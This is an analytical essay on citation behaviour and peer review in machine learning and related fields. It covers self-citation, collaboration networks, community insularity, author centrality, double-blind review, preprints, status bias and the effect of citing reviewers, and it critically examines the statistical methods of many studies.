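King and colleagues also found that men cite themselves more than women do. They inferred gender from first names and counted authorships, where an authorship is one person's place on one paper. Men had 78.1% of the authorships and made 84.8% of the self-citations, or 56% more self-citations per authorship than women. The gap was 70% over the last two decades of the data, which end in 2011. Women did not cite themselves at all in 78.8% of their authorships, compared with 68.6% for men.

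Men may cite themselves more because they have had longer careers and so have more earlier papers to cite, not because they promote themselves more. King and colleagues couldn't control for this because they could match names on two papers but couldn't follow individuals over time. Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière could follow individuals. They still found men more likely to be among the heaviest self-citers after controlling for how much each person had published and how often others cited that work, so some of the gap seems to come from habit.

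### When self-citation matters

Self-citation can't directly explain why the most famous machine learning papers are cited so often, because a team's own output limits how many times it can cite any one of its papers. Suppose a team cites its own paper in five later papers. If the original has 12 citations in all, removing the self-citations leaves seven, a fall of 42%. If it has 5,000, removing them lowers the count by only 0.1%. Even a researcher who cited the original in 100 later papers would account for only 2% of the 5,000.

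Self-citations can add up over a researcher's career, because each new paper can cite all the earlier ones. The maximum for *n* papers is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, or 41,905 for 290 papers. King and colleagues mention a prominent scholar with more than 290 papers, each of which cites slightly more than five of his earlier ones on average. These self-citations make up more than 1,500 of his nearly 7,000 citations, or about 22%.

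The h-index can be even more sensitive to self-citations if they go to the right papers. The five papers above, with 0, 1, 2, 7 and 90 citations, give an h-index of 2. A single self-citation to the paper with two citations raises it to 3, although total citations rise by only 1%. Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière found that self-citations add about 3–5% to researchers' h-index on average. But in the most extreme cases, a researcher with an h-index of 30 would have had one of 15 without self-citations.

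Self-citations might also attract citations from other people. King and colleagues quote an earlier estimate that each additional self-citation yields three citations from others over five years. That can't hold for every paper, because the five self-citations in the 12-citation example would then have produced 15 citations from other people, and the paper has only seven. Authors also tend to continue their most promising work, which others would have cited anyway, so the estimate may largely reflect the quality of the papers.

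### Co-authors and their co-authors

Self-citation rates leave out citations from friends, so Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière also counted citations from a researcher's co-authors on the cited paper and from former collaborators. In the natural sciences, removing these and the researcher's own citations would lower an h-index of 5 by 15% on average, one of 30 by 20%, and one of 60 by almost 25%. Established researchers thus gain more from their networks than beginners do. Still, a scientist with an h-index of 60 would have one of about 45 without these citations.

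The picture is similar in American economics. *Citation proximus* (Kozlowski, Pradier and colleagues, 2025) measured the distance between citing and cited papers in the collaboration network, which links authors who have written papers together. Two papers are at distance 0 if they share an author, 1 if an author of one has written with an author of the other, and so on. Nearly 20% of citations were at distance 0. Most of the others were centred on distance 4, where the authors may well never have met, while two papers picked at random were typically at distance 6. Economists therefore mostly cite people outside their immediate circle, but they cite people near them more often than random choice would predict.

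People outside a researcher's circle write far more papers than people inside it, so citations to the circle have to be compared with the number expected by chance. *A small world of citations?* (2011) makes this comparison for references to co-authors and to co-authors' co-authors. *A network-based citation indicator of scientific performance* (2018) calculates the probability that a paper at a given distance in the co-author network will cite an author, and finds that it is higher at short distances. But people usually write papers with others who work on the same subject, so two authors who are close in the network are also likely to work on similar topics.

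### Language, learning and vision

The most detailed recent data on machine learning and neighbouring fields cover whole communities. In *How Does Research Evolve?*, Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026) collected 32,559 papers from 2015 to 2024 and sorted them by conference or journal into language, machine learning and computer vision. They then built a citation graph with 573,126 links between papers, each labelled with a relationship such as "extends", "addresses a limitation of" or "disputes".

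A program generated these links, so they are not references that authors wrote. For four of the six types of link, the program searched the papers for sentences that state, for example, a limitation or a plan for future work. A language model checked whether the surrounding text supported each sentence, and the program then linked the supported claims to pairs of papers with related content. For the other two types, it joined papers based only on very similar abstracts and suitable publication dates. Three annotators checked 300 links, and their majority verdict agreed with the program's label 79.9% of the time.

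Muntakim and colleagues compared the links within each community with a baseline in which a paper is equally likely to cite any paper in the collection. From 2022 to 2024, the three communities had 2.1 to 2.7 times as many internal links as expected under this baseline. But papers on the same subject tend to have similar abstracts, so a graph built largely from similarity in content would show this pattern even if the authors had never cited one another.

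Muntakim and colleagues repeated the calculation with real references. They had reference lists for 21,633 of the papers, which gave them 138,049 citations within the collection. The table shows both sets of ratios. Its last two columns follow from the others. The highest possible ratio is 1 divided by a community's share of the papers, and the share of citations that stay inside the community is the ratio for real citations multiplied by its share of the papers.

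| Community | Share of papers | Ratio for inferred links | Ratio for real citations | Highest possible ratio | Real citations that stay inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 41.3% | 2.07 | 1.99 | 2.42 | 82% |
| Machine learning | 28.7% | 2.71 | 2.26 | 3.48 | 65% |
| Vision | 30.0% | 2.41 | 2.12 | 3.33 | 64% |

Language researchers are the least inward-looking of the three communities when measured by the ratios, but clearly the most inward-looking when measured by the share of citations that stay inside the community. Their ratio is low partly because a large community can't reach as high a ratio as a small one. Muntakim and colleagues say that an earlier study, *We Are Who We Cite* (2023), had already reported growing insularity in language research.

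Vision papers cite language papers at only 0.11 times the baseline rate, and language papers cite vision papers at only 0.06 times. But vision papers cite machine learning papers slightly more than the baseline predicts, at 1.12 times the rate. Muntakim and colleagues conclude that all six citation flows between communities fall below the baseline, but this is true only of the inferred links.

The communities are also defined more crudely than their names suggest. "Machine learning" here means NeurIPS and leaves out ICML and ICLR. If a NeurIPS paper about recognising objects in photographs cites a similar paper from a vision conference, that counts as a machine learning paper citing another community.

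### Why a uniform baseline can't reveal a clique

A uniform baseline doesn't account for topic, and someone writing about machine translation has little reason to cite a method for tracking pedestrians in video. If language researchers wrote 80% of the papers relevant to the average language paper, the 82% of citations that stay inside their community would be only 1.03 times the expected share. Likewise, a group that writes 10% of all papers and gives itself 27% of its citations has a ratio of 2.7 against a uniform baseline, but the ratio would be only 1.08 if the group wrote 25% of the papers relevant to its work.

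A uniform baseline can also miss a clique. If thirty language researchers constantly cited one another and ignored equally good work by other language researchers, the ratio for the language community would not change, because the citations would stay within that community either way. Ratios for whole communities are therefore little help in detecting deliberate citation trading, or in measuring how much the founders of deep learning favoured one another. Gnewuch and Ruas did not match papers by topic either when they measured insularity by source of funding.

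### AI safety and AI ethics

Similar problems affect *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), which measured how separate AI safety and AI ethics researchers are. Both groups want to prevent harm from AI, but safety researchers mostly work on keeping advanced systems reliable and under human control, while ethics researchers mostly work on bias, accountability and harms that are already happening. The study's network records coauthorship but not citations, so it shows who researchers work with rather than who they cite.

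Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for keywords typical of safety and ethics research, used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, and kept 6,442. They labelled each paper as safety, ethics or mixed based on its keywords, and each author based on their papers. Among the 4,564 people with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category.

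Roytburg and Miller also looked at the shortest chains of co-authors connecting a safety researcher with an ethics researcher. The 1% of authors with the most collaborators, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of these chains. To judge whether that is unusual, they used two null models, which are randomised versions of the network. One keeps the collaborations but shuffles the safety and ethics labels among authors. The other rewires the collaborations at random while keeping each author's number of collaborators the same.

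| Share of shortest paths between safety and ethics | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Through the top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Through the top 5%, after removing the 200 best-connected authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

With the labels shuffled, the top 1% of authors still lie on 52.9% of the paths, so most of the 58.0% has nothing to do with a division between safety and ethics. A few people in this network have so many collaborators that they would connect almost any two groups. The difference of about 5 percentage points is statistically significant but much less striking than the 58.0% figure.

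Roytburg and Miller also call the connection between the fields extremely fragile, and write that removing the best-connected authors weakens it far faster than in the null models. Their figures don't support the comparison. After they remove 200 authors, the share of paths through the top 5% falls by 37 percentage points in the real network, compared with 39 in the null model with shuffled labels and 59 in the one with rewired links.

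Better evidence of a division is that only 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. But the labels exaggerate the separation. Two people whose only papers are two safety papers they wrote together will each get the safety label, and their collaboration then counts as evidence that safety researchers stick together. Shuffling removes this built-in agreement between co-authors, so a real network will look more divided than a shuffled one even if its members choose their co-authors without regard to field.

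Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that people who never write papers together may still read and use each other's work. Their study can't show whether safety or ethics researchers overlook relevant papers from the other field.

### What a topic-matched test would need

A fair test of whether researchers favour their own circle would compare each paper they cite with similar papers they could just as well have cited. These would be papers on the same narrow problem, from about the same time, with about as many citations when the researchers were writing. If researchers do favour their circle, they should cite papers by past collaborators more often than similar papers by strangers.

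The collaborators' papers may be better, so the test also needs a comparison with citations from outsiders. Suppose a group wrote 25% of the relevant papers, and its members give 27% of their citations to the group. If outsiders working on the same problem also give it 27%, there is no sign of favouritism. If they give it 15%, the group's members cite it 1.8 times as often as outsiders, and acquaintance becomes a plausible reason. The test should also count only collaborations that began before the citation, because people sometimes start working with someone whose paper they have already cited.

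Kozlowski and colleagues came closest to this in economics. They took 264,436 pairs of papers in which one cites the other and 257,199 random pairs with no citation between them. For each pair, they recorded the authors' distance in the collaboration network, the similarity of the titles and abstracts, and the total citations of the most-cited author of the older paper. They used a statistical model to estimate how much each of these affects the chance of a citation, holding the others constant. The model included a separate term for each cited paper to account for differences in quality.

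Economists seem to cite their co-authors more than similarity of content explains. Compared with a distance of six or more steps in the co-author network, a shared author raised the chance of a citation by about 25 percentage points, and a direct co-author raised it by more than 10. Similar content had an effect between these two. The cited author's fame mattered far less, about as much as being four steps away in the network.

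The size of the effect is harder to interpret. About half the pairs in the sample involve a citation, compared with only about one in ten thousand in the whole collection, so a co-author's real chance of a citation is far less than 10 percentage points higher. Abstracts are also only a rough guide to relevance. Two papers on minimum wages can have similar abstracts, but a researcher who uses the same data set as only one of them has better reason to cite that one. Past co-authors are especially likely to share such details. Kozlowski and colleagues also calculated the distances between authors from all the papers published between 2008 and 2023, so some pairs may have started to collaborate only after the citation.

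Lerner and colleagues used another method on cancer research. They compared each paper's actual authors and references with invented combinations of the same size. Their model estimates which features make the real combination more likely, while accounting for the tendency to cite papers on the same topic. It can handle hundreds of thousands of papers on ordinary computers, so computing power shouldn't be an obstacle to applying it to machine learning. But the study sorted 590,000 papers into 32 topics, an average of more than 18,000 per topic, which is much too coarse to identify the alternatives that an author could reasonably have cited.

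Nobody appears to have tested whether machine learning researchers cite their personal circles more than other people's work on the same topics. In computer science more broadly, Nakajima, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Systemic Gendered Citation Imbalance in Computer Science*, compared 752,742 citations with randomised ones that preserve features of the real network, including authors' tendency to cite papers that resemble their own. They found that papers with a woman as first or last author receive fewer citations than expected, especially at the top conferences. Because they were studying gender, they removed self-citations and citations to the co-authors of a paper's first or last author, which a test for cliques would need. Somebody could probably run that test by restoring those citations to the data.

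Even a well-designed test could miss some favouritism. If only a group and its followers use the group's new name for a method, a search for similar texts will mostly find the group's own papers. The search will leave out older or rival work that uses another name, so the group's citations will look fair.

### Are specialised communities a problem?

The best argument for citing oneself and one's circle is that this work is often the most relevant. Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière compared the abstracts of citing and cited papers and found that they were most similar for self-citations, followed by citations between collaborators and then all other citations. Part of this is surely style, since people reuse their own vocabulary. But if most self-citations were padding, one would expect the opposite pattern. The similarity dropped sharply among researchers whose own work made up a large share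 of their references, so the heaviest self-citers do seem to include less relevant work.

Some research also depends on what the same team built before. Four of the six systems papers with the highest self-citation rates in Frachtenberg's data came from computer architecture conferences, and he suggests that groups in that field build mainly on their own past research. A team that has spent years designing a processor must cite its earlier designs, which few others may be able to use. Specialists can also check one another's claims in ways outsiders can't.

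Specialists who mostly cite one another may not notice when people elsewhere have solved their problem or found a flaw in their methods. Cunningham and Greene (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks*, looked for such cases in explainable AI, which tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. They used a program to group 20,604 papers into research areas by their citations. One of the most isolated areas was the diagnosis of COVID-19 from chest scans. They point to a separate review of machine learning systems for this purpose, which found that none was fit for clinical use because of flaws in the methods. Isolation may have contributed to these flaws, but so may the rush to respond to the pandemic.

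Cunningham and Greene also predicted how often each pair of areas should cite each other, based on how similar their texts were and whether they cited the same other areas. This is a kind of topic-matched baseline, but for areas rather than people, and they used it to find missing citations rather than excessive ones. Some areas that work on similar medical images cited each other much less than predicted. The program had defined the areas by dividing the literature where citations were sparse, so some gaps were bound to appear, but researchers who study similar images would probably still benefit from reading each other's papers.

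Roytburg and Miller make a similar case for safety and ethics. Safety researchers study interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model, and ethics researchers study transparency, which means making automated decisions understandable to the people they affect. Both kinds of research address the difficulty of seeing why a model does what it does. If each group has methods the other could use, both lose by staying separate, whereas language researchers probably lose very little by ignoring work on tracking pedestrians.

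## Do well-connected authors get more credit for similar work?

Connections could bring authors credit from strangers as well as from friends. Strangers may think better of a paper because they recognise a name on it, or may hear of it sooner because its authors know many people. Testing this means comparing papers of equal quality by authors of different standing. Some researchers have tried to adjust statistically for a paper's content, and others have shown reviewers the same paper with and without its authors' names.

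### How central is an author?

In *Beyond Content*, Jie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) statistically analyzed 17,942 papers published at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR between 2005 and 2024. They tested whether centrality, a measure of how well placed an author is in the collaboration network, predicts citations.

Closeness centrality did best of the standard measures. An author's closeness is the number of other authors in the network divided by the sum of the shortest distances to them. Suppose Ana has written a paper with Ben, Ben with Carla, Carla with Dan, and Dan with Eve. Carla is one step from Ben and Dan and two steps from Ana and Eve, which adds up to six, so her closeness is 4/6, or 0.67. Ben's is 4/7, or 0.57. Ana, at one end of the chain, has distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a closeness of 0.40. Ben and Carla have two co-authors each, so they have the same degree centrality, which is based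 on the number of co-authors.

If Ana and Eve write a paper together, the chain becomes a ring and all five authors have a closeness of 0.67. Ben's closeness rises even though he had no part in the new paper, so an author's centrality can change without any change in the author's own work.

Jie and colleagues also tried betweenness centrality, which measures how often an author lies on the shortest path between two others, and PageRank, which gives more weight to links with well-connected people. They added their own variant of closeness, which accounts for how recently and how often two people have collaborated.

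### Centrality and citations

For each paper, Jie and colleagues built the network only from papers published in earlier years, so citations to the paper could not have made its authors more central. They measured success by citation percentile, the share of papers from the same year with no more citations than that paper.

Closeness over the previous eight years had a correlation of 0.378 with citation percentile, accounting for about 14% of the variance. The correlation was 0.284 for degree, 0.263 for the number of authors on the paper, and 0.195 for betweenness. Closeness predicted citations better when the network covered the previous 16 years (0.389) than when it covered only the year before publication (0.313). A long-established position therefore seems to matter more than recent collaborations, though people in such positions have usually also done good work for a long time.

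Jie and colleagues then used regression on papers from 2015 to 2020 to control for the conference, the year, the number of authors, the lengths of the title and abstract, and the text itself. To control for the text, they trained BERT, a language model that turns words into embeddings (lists of numbers representing meaning), to predict a paper's citation percentile, and they included that prediction in the regression. They chose beta regression, which keeps predictions between 0 and 100%, because ordinary linear regression can predict impossible percentiles, such as 110%. The choice made hardly any difference to the accuracy.

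Centrality improved predictions of citation percentiles only slightly. Adding closeness to the regression raised the share of variance explained from 60.45% to 60.77%. Jie and colleagues also trained four kinds of prediction model, and including centrality cut the mean squared error by 2.4% to 4.8%. In the model with the lowest error, the average error fell from 15.1 percentile points to 14.7.

Papers did better if they had a co-author at least 50% more central than the first author, and this effect looks larger than the others. From the coefficient of about 0.1, I calculate a gain of roughly 4 percentile points for a paper near the middle of the ranking. Jie and colleagues connect this with honorary authorship, in which a prominent person is named on a paper they contributed little to. But their data don't show who did the work, and an experienced co-author may well have made the paper better.

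### Does centrality cause the citations?

Jie and colleagues write that network position drives differences in citations, although they acknowledge limits to what they can say about causes. Measuring centrality before publication rules out the possibility that the paper's citations made its authors central. A common cause could still explain both, since good researchers attract collaborators and write good papers.

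The text control only partly solves this problem, because a title and abstract reveal a paper's topic much better than its quality. Two papers can report the same improvement in their abstracts even if only one has experiments that others can reproduce. Still, adding the text control reduced the coefficient for the first author's centrality by over 60%, from 8.77 to 3.36, so a good measure of quality might account for much of the remaining association.

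The control may also remove too much. Well-connected people may hear early which topics will soon be popular, and a regression that holds topic constant leaves out this advantage. BERT's training data also came from the same three conferences. If it included many of the papers in the regression, BERT's predictions for them would be unrealistically good, leaving less for centrality to explain.

Jie and colleagues chose the new centrality measure's parameters to maximise its correlation with citations among papers from 2015 and 2016, then used papers from those years again in the regression. This makes the measure look only slightly better than it is, since ordinary closeness correlated with citations almost as well (0.378, against 0.380 for the new measure). Jie and colleagues had also assumed that old collaborations matter less than recent ones, yet the best fit gave a ten-year-old collaboration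 about seven times the weight of a current one. The measure may therefore partly reflect seniority.

A causal claim would need a case where an author's centrality changed for reasons unrelated to their own work, as Ben's did when Ana and Eve wrote their paper. If Ben's existing papers then started to gain citations faster than similar papers by people whose position had not changed, the papers' quality could not be the reason, because he had already written them. The comparison papers would have to be on the same topic, because Ana and Eve might have made that topic more popular.

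### Showing and hiding names

That study included only papers that had passed peer review. If reviewers are lenient towards well-known authors, more of those authors' weaker papers get accepted, which lowers their average citations and hides some of their advantage. Reviewers' decisions therefore need to be examined separately.

The best-known computer science experiment on this question took place at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining that had always shown reviewers the authors' names. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) randomly divided the reviewers into two groups and let only one group see the names. Nearly all of the 500 papers had two reviewers from each group. Tomkins and colleagues used the blind reviewers' scores to measure quality, then tested whether the other group favoured certain authors more than the quality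 of their papers explained.

Reviewers who saw authors' names apparently favoured papers from well-known authors and institutions. The odds of a positive review were 1.63 times as high for papers with a famous author, 1.58 times for those from a top university and 2.10 times for those from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. A paper that would otherwise have a 25% chance of a positive review would have a chance of about 35%, 34% or 41%, respectively. Reviewers who saw names also volunteered to review fewer papers (19.9 on average, against 24.9 for those who didn't) and leaned towards papers from top institutions, so papers may have been matched to reviewers differently in the two groups.

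WSDM adopted double-blind review the next year. But Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, showed that the statistical test can find bias where there is none. Suppose famous authors write better papers on average, and blind reviewers give the same score to a famous author's paper and an unknown author's paper. Blind scores are unreliable (the correlation between two blind reviewers of the same paper was only 0.38), so the famous author's paper is more likely to be the better one. Reviewers who see the names but ignore them will then tend to prefer it, and this preference will show up in the test as bias. In some of Stelmakh and colleagues' simulations, a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time gave them at least half the time. They did not claim that WSDM's reviewers were unbiased.

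The centrality study has the same weakness. BERT's prediction is an unreliable measure of quality, so centrality could be statistically significant even if no reader cared who wrote a paper.

ICLR, which publishes its reviews, began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2018. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy, 2021) compared submissions from 2017 and 2018, ranking them by their authors' average citations. Review scores fell significantly only for the top third. Acceptance rates did not change significantly, perhaps because many papers in the top third were good enough to get in anyway.

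This is weak evidence that reviewers had been favouring prestigious authors. In Sun and colleagues' regression, scores fell by about 0.3 points on a ten-point scale for the most prestigious authors and 0.2 for the least, and the difference was far from significant (p = 0.68). Reviewers may have become stricter with everybody. Sun and colleagues correctly point out that a linear regression can miss an effect confined to the most prestigious authors, but comparing two years isn't enough to show whether reviewers favoured them.

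They also found that the papers ICLR rejected in 2018 received fewer citations than those it rejected in 2017, and took this as a sign that blind reviewers were better at spotting weak work. They acknowledge that blind reviewers may instead be harsher on novel ideas, which are slow to attract citations.

A change to the scoring form may have helped unknown authors more. In 2019, when reviewers used a ten-point scale, a drop of ten percentiles in prestige was associated with about a 3.0 percentage point lower chance of acceptance. In 2020, when reviewers had only four possible scores, the difference was 1.8 points. A coarser scale may leave reviewers less room to express a slight preference for a familiar name, though again other things may have changed between the two years.

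Comparisons between conferences also suggest that authors' names influence reviewers. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* examined 71 computer science conferences and found that newcomers to a conference had a smaller share of its papers where reviewers could see names. The policy may not explain the difference, however, because conferences that want newcomers may be more likely to hide names.

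### Preprints give names away

Preprints that carry their authors' names can defeat double-blind review. *To ArXiv or not to ArXiv* (Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2022) found that authors had put 36% of ICML 2021 submissions on arXiv before reviewing ended. In its anonymous survey of the conference's reviewers, 36% of respondents said they had deliberately searched online for a paper they were reviewing. Only 16% of reviewers answered, and those who had broken the spirit of the rules by searching may have been less willing to reply.

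When a submission was on arXiv, 8.4% of its reviewers had already come across it outside reviewing and didn't need to search for it. The figure was 10.9% for papers from the top ten institutions and 7.2% for the rest, so prestigious groups got somewhat more attention before review. These groups were also more likely to post early.

Papers on arXiv get accepted more often. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021) reports that in 2020 ICLR accepted 30.5% of the submissions posted there before its decisions, compared with 17.2% of the others. But authors may post the papers they are proudest of, and some early preprints are improved versions of papers that another conference rejected.

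Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Causal Effect of Early ArXiving on Paper Acceptance*, tried to separate the effect of posting a paper early on arXiv from the effect of its quality. They paired each of 1,486 ICLR submissions posted before the review deadline with one that had not been posted by then, matching them by year, topic, number of authors, and the authors' citations and institutions. At first, early posting seemed to raise the chance of acceptance by roughly 10 percentage points. But the early papers also later received about twice as many citations as their partners, which suggests that they were better.

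Elazar and colleagues therefore used later citations to adjust for quality. Suppose papers posted early are 10 percentage points more likely to be accepted and 8 points more likely to become highly cited. If posting early has no effect on citations, and quality affects both outcomes equally, then quality explains 8 of the 10 points and early posting explains the other 2. They repeated the calculation with nine definitions of "highly cited". The estimated effect of early posting was below 4 points for seven of the nine definitions, and it was not statistically significant for four of the nine.

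The method assumes that early posting doesn't bring citations, which Elazar and colleagues say nobody can check. The assumption may well be false, because authors who post first may get credit for an idea while others wait for reviews, and acceptance itself can attract readers. If so, the calculation would subtract part of the real effect. An earlier study by Feldman and colleagues found more citations for papers posted early, but it didn't adjust for quality, and it counted citations by calendar year, which gives a paper posted in January much more time to collect them than one posted in November.

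Who benefits matters more for fairness. Before the adjustment for quality, the estimated gain was 2.4 points for papers from the top ten institutions and about 12 points for others. Critics of preprints fear the reverse, though the estimates are too uncertain to establish a difference. In Rastogi and colleagues' data, prestige was also no more closely tied to acceptance when authors' names were easy to find. The correlation between an institution's rank and acceptance at ICML was 0.11 for papers on arXiv and 0.16 for the rest.

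*An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) reached a different conclusion for three universities. Among ICLR 2020 papers with similar review scores, being on arXiv significantly helped papers from Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell, but not those from other top-ten universities or lower-ranked ones. The results would be more convincing if there were a reason, fixed in advance, to group those three separately, because trying different groupings can produce a significant result by chance.

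Conferences have disagreed about whether authors may publicize papers under review. Until January 2024, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language, barred authors from posting or discussing a submission online from a month before the deadline until the end of reviewing. NeurIPS and ICML did not prohibit preprints when Rastogi and colleagues wrote, while CVPR, a leading vision conference, banned authors from advertising submissions on social media during review.

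The paper that reviewers receive must still be anonymous. In its 2026 formatting instructions, NeurIPS tells authors to cite their own published work in the third person, as "the previous work of Jones et al." and not "our previous work". If they cite one of their own papers that is not widely available, they must hide its authors' names and attach an anonymous copy. Reviewers may still suspect who wrote a paper if half its references are to the same person's work. Rastogi and colleagues cite a test at three double-blind conferences in which reviewers did not guess who the authors were in 70–86% of reviews. When they did guess, they named at least one author correctly 72–85% of the time.

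### A Nobel laureate's name

The cleanest evidence on status comes from finance. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, sent one manuscript to many reviewers and varied only the name on it. Its real authors were Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. They worked at the same institute and had not posted or presented the paper anywhere, so reviewers could not look it up.

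The table covers the 313 reviewers who agreed to review before seeing any name. Each then received the manuscript with one author's name or with none.

| Name on the manuscript | Reviews | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 102 | 22.5% | 18.6% | 38.2% | 20.6% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 1.8% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 101 | 65.3% | 24.8% | 7.9% | 2.0% |

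The names were assigned at random, so neither quality nor topic can explain these differences. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave the paper higher marks for novelty and for how well the data supported its conclusions. Huber and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which a good opinion of the author improves reviewers' opinion of the paper. They doubt that friendship was the reason, since few reviewers can have known Smith personally and Smith would not learn who the reviewers were.

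Some invitations named the author. Of those who replied, 38.5% agreed to review when the name was Smith's, compared with 28.5% when it was Inoua's. Reviewers who agreed after seeing Inoua's name judged the paper less harshly than those who learned it later. Under ordinary single-blind review, where the invitation may name the author, Smith still had an advantage compared with anonymous review, but Inoua's disadvantage was no longer statistically significant.

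The experiment used a single paper and two authors, one very famous and one almost unknown. Most machine learning authors are much closer in standing, and many reviewers would not recognise either of two typical names. Status may also matter less when it belongs to an institution. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts attributed to different countries and universities, and found only weak effects. The study did not cover computer science, and an abstract gives a reader less to judge than a full paper.

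Double-blind review should weaken the effect further. Smith's name lowered the share of reviewers recommending rejection by about 26 percentage points compared with no name. If a machine learning author's name had the same effect on reviewers who knew it, and 11% of reviewers recognised the preprint, the average reduction would be about 3 points. If 36% of reviewers found out who the author was, it would be about 9 points. The 9-point figure is probably too high, because the reviewers who admitted to searching may have looked up only one of the papers they were reviewing and may not have found it.

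Double-blind review doesn't protect against a halo effect once a paper is public, because everyone deciding whether to read or cite it can see who wrote it. The effect could therefore influence citations more than acceptance. Huber and colleagues did not measure citations. The centrality study did, but it could not hold paper quality fixed.

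## Can citing or colluding with reviewers get papers accepted?

Reviewers can see whether a paper cites them even when the authors' names are hidden. Authors might cite likely reviewers in the hope of a kinder review, and some make private deals with reviewers. Citing a reviewer seems to raise the score a little even when everyone is honest. The deals are misconduct, and at least one large conference has banned people for trying to make them.

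### Reviewers who find their own work cited

Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in *Cite-seeing and Reviewing*, studied the initial reviews at ICML 2020 and at EC 2021, a smaller conference on economics and computation. They counted a reviewer as cited if the submission cited at least one of the reviewer's papers. Cited and uncited reviewers might give different scores for five reasons unrelated to bias.

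| Other reason for a difference in scores | How the researchers handled it |
|---|---|
| An uncited reviewer may rightly mark a paper down for ignoring his or her relevant work | They read reviews and removed papers where the complaint was fair, except in the larger ICML analysis |
| Papers that cite none of their reviewers may be weaker or off topic | They compared cited and uncited reviewers of the same paper |
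| Cited reviewers may know the subject better, and experts may be stricter or more lenient | They used reviewers' ratings of their own expertise and, at ICML, the overlap between the submission and the reviewer's past papers |
| Reviewers may be kinder to papers they asked to review | They used the preferences reviewers had stated beforehand |
| Senior reviewers may be more lenient and have more papers to cite | They used each conference's division of reviewers into senior and junior |

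Comparing reviewers of the same paper matters most, because nobody can measure a paper's quality directly. The researchers assumed that a score is roughly

*a* + *b*₁ × quality + *b*₂ × expertise + *b*₃ × preference + *b*₄ × seniority + *c* × citation,

where citation is 1 for a cited reviewer and 0 for an uncited one. Suppose a cited reviewer gives a paper 4 and an uncited reviewer gives it 3. Both read the same paper, so the quality term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The one-point gap must come from differences in expertise, preference or seniority, from the citation, or from chance. Over hundreds of papers, regression can estimate *c*, the part that goes with the citation.

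The comparison works only for papers with at least one cited and one uncited reviewer, which left 1,314 papers and 1,717 reviewers. Because EC was small, its organisers adjusted reviewer assignments to include more cited reviewers. For ICML, the researchers also ran a stricter comparison that paired reviewers of the same paper who matched on expertise, preference and seniority.

| Analysis | Papers | Extra score from a cited reviewer | 95% confidence interval |
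|---|---|---|---|
| EC, regression | 283 | 0.23 on a 5-point scale | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| ICML, regression | 1,031 | 0.16 on a 6-point scale | 0.05 to 0.27 |
| ICML, matched pairs | 60 | 0.42 on a 6-point scale | 0.10 to 0.73 |

The study's summary gives the ICML effect as "up to 0.42", but that figure comes from only 60 papers. The estimate of 0.16 is more precise but may still be slightly too high, because the ICML regression included papers with fair complaints about missing citations. The researchers checked 63 pairings of a paper with an uncited reviewer and found three such complaints. If each complaint lowered the reviewer's score by one point, the three together would lower the uncited reviewers' average by about 0.05, nearly a third of the apparent effect.

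### What the extra score is worth

Stelmakh and colleagues calculated that one extra point from one reviewer moves a submission up by 11% on average when papers are ranked by mean score. This presumably means 11% of the whole list, or about 55 places among EC's 496 submissions and 549 among ICML's 4,991. At EC, the average gain from a cited reviewer is 0.23 points, which would move a paper up by 2.5% of the list, or about 13 places. At ICML, the paper would rise by 1.8% of the list (88 places) using the regression estimate and 4.6% (231 places) using the estimate from matched pairs.

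Reviewers give whole points, so these averages hide a lot of variation. At EC, an effect of 0.23 could mean that about one cited reviewer in four adds a point and the rest add nothing. Most papers are also too far from the acceptance threshold for 13 places to matter. If conferences simply accepted the top 20% of the ranking, moving up 2.5% of the list would increase a typical paper's chance of acceptance by about 2.5 percentage points. In practice, the organisers also consider the text of the reviews, the authors' replies and the reviewers' discussion.

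An author who tries to exploit the bias will gain less, because authors don't know who will review their paper. Suppose 60 people are plausible reviewers, three of them will get the paper, and the author adds citations to ten of the 60. On average, the author will have cited 0.5 of the three reviewers, so the expected gain is half of 2.5%, or 1.25% of the list. The extra citations might also annoy reviewers who notice they are irrelevant.

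### Bias without bad intent

Stelmakh and colleagues stress that their result isn't evidence of unethical behaviour. Authors may have cited reviewers because the work was relevant, and reviewers may not have noticed that the citation affected them. Even a small, unconscious preference is unfair to authors who don't benefit from it. It could particularly disadvantage outsiders, because somebody who solves a familiar problem with methods from another field will naturally cite fewer of the specialists who are likely to review the paper.

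The study may also have measured reviewers' interest in the topic as well as their pleasure at being cited. A reviewer who helped start a line of research probably thinks its questions are important, and would like a new paper on them even if it cited somebody else. The measures of expertise and preference capture some of this interest, but surely not all of it. An experiment could give some reviewers a version of the paper without the citation, but leaving out a relevant citation would also make the paper slightly worse.

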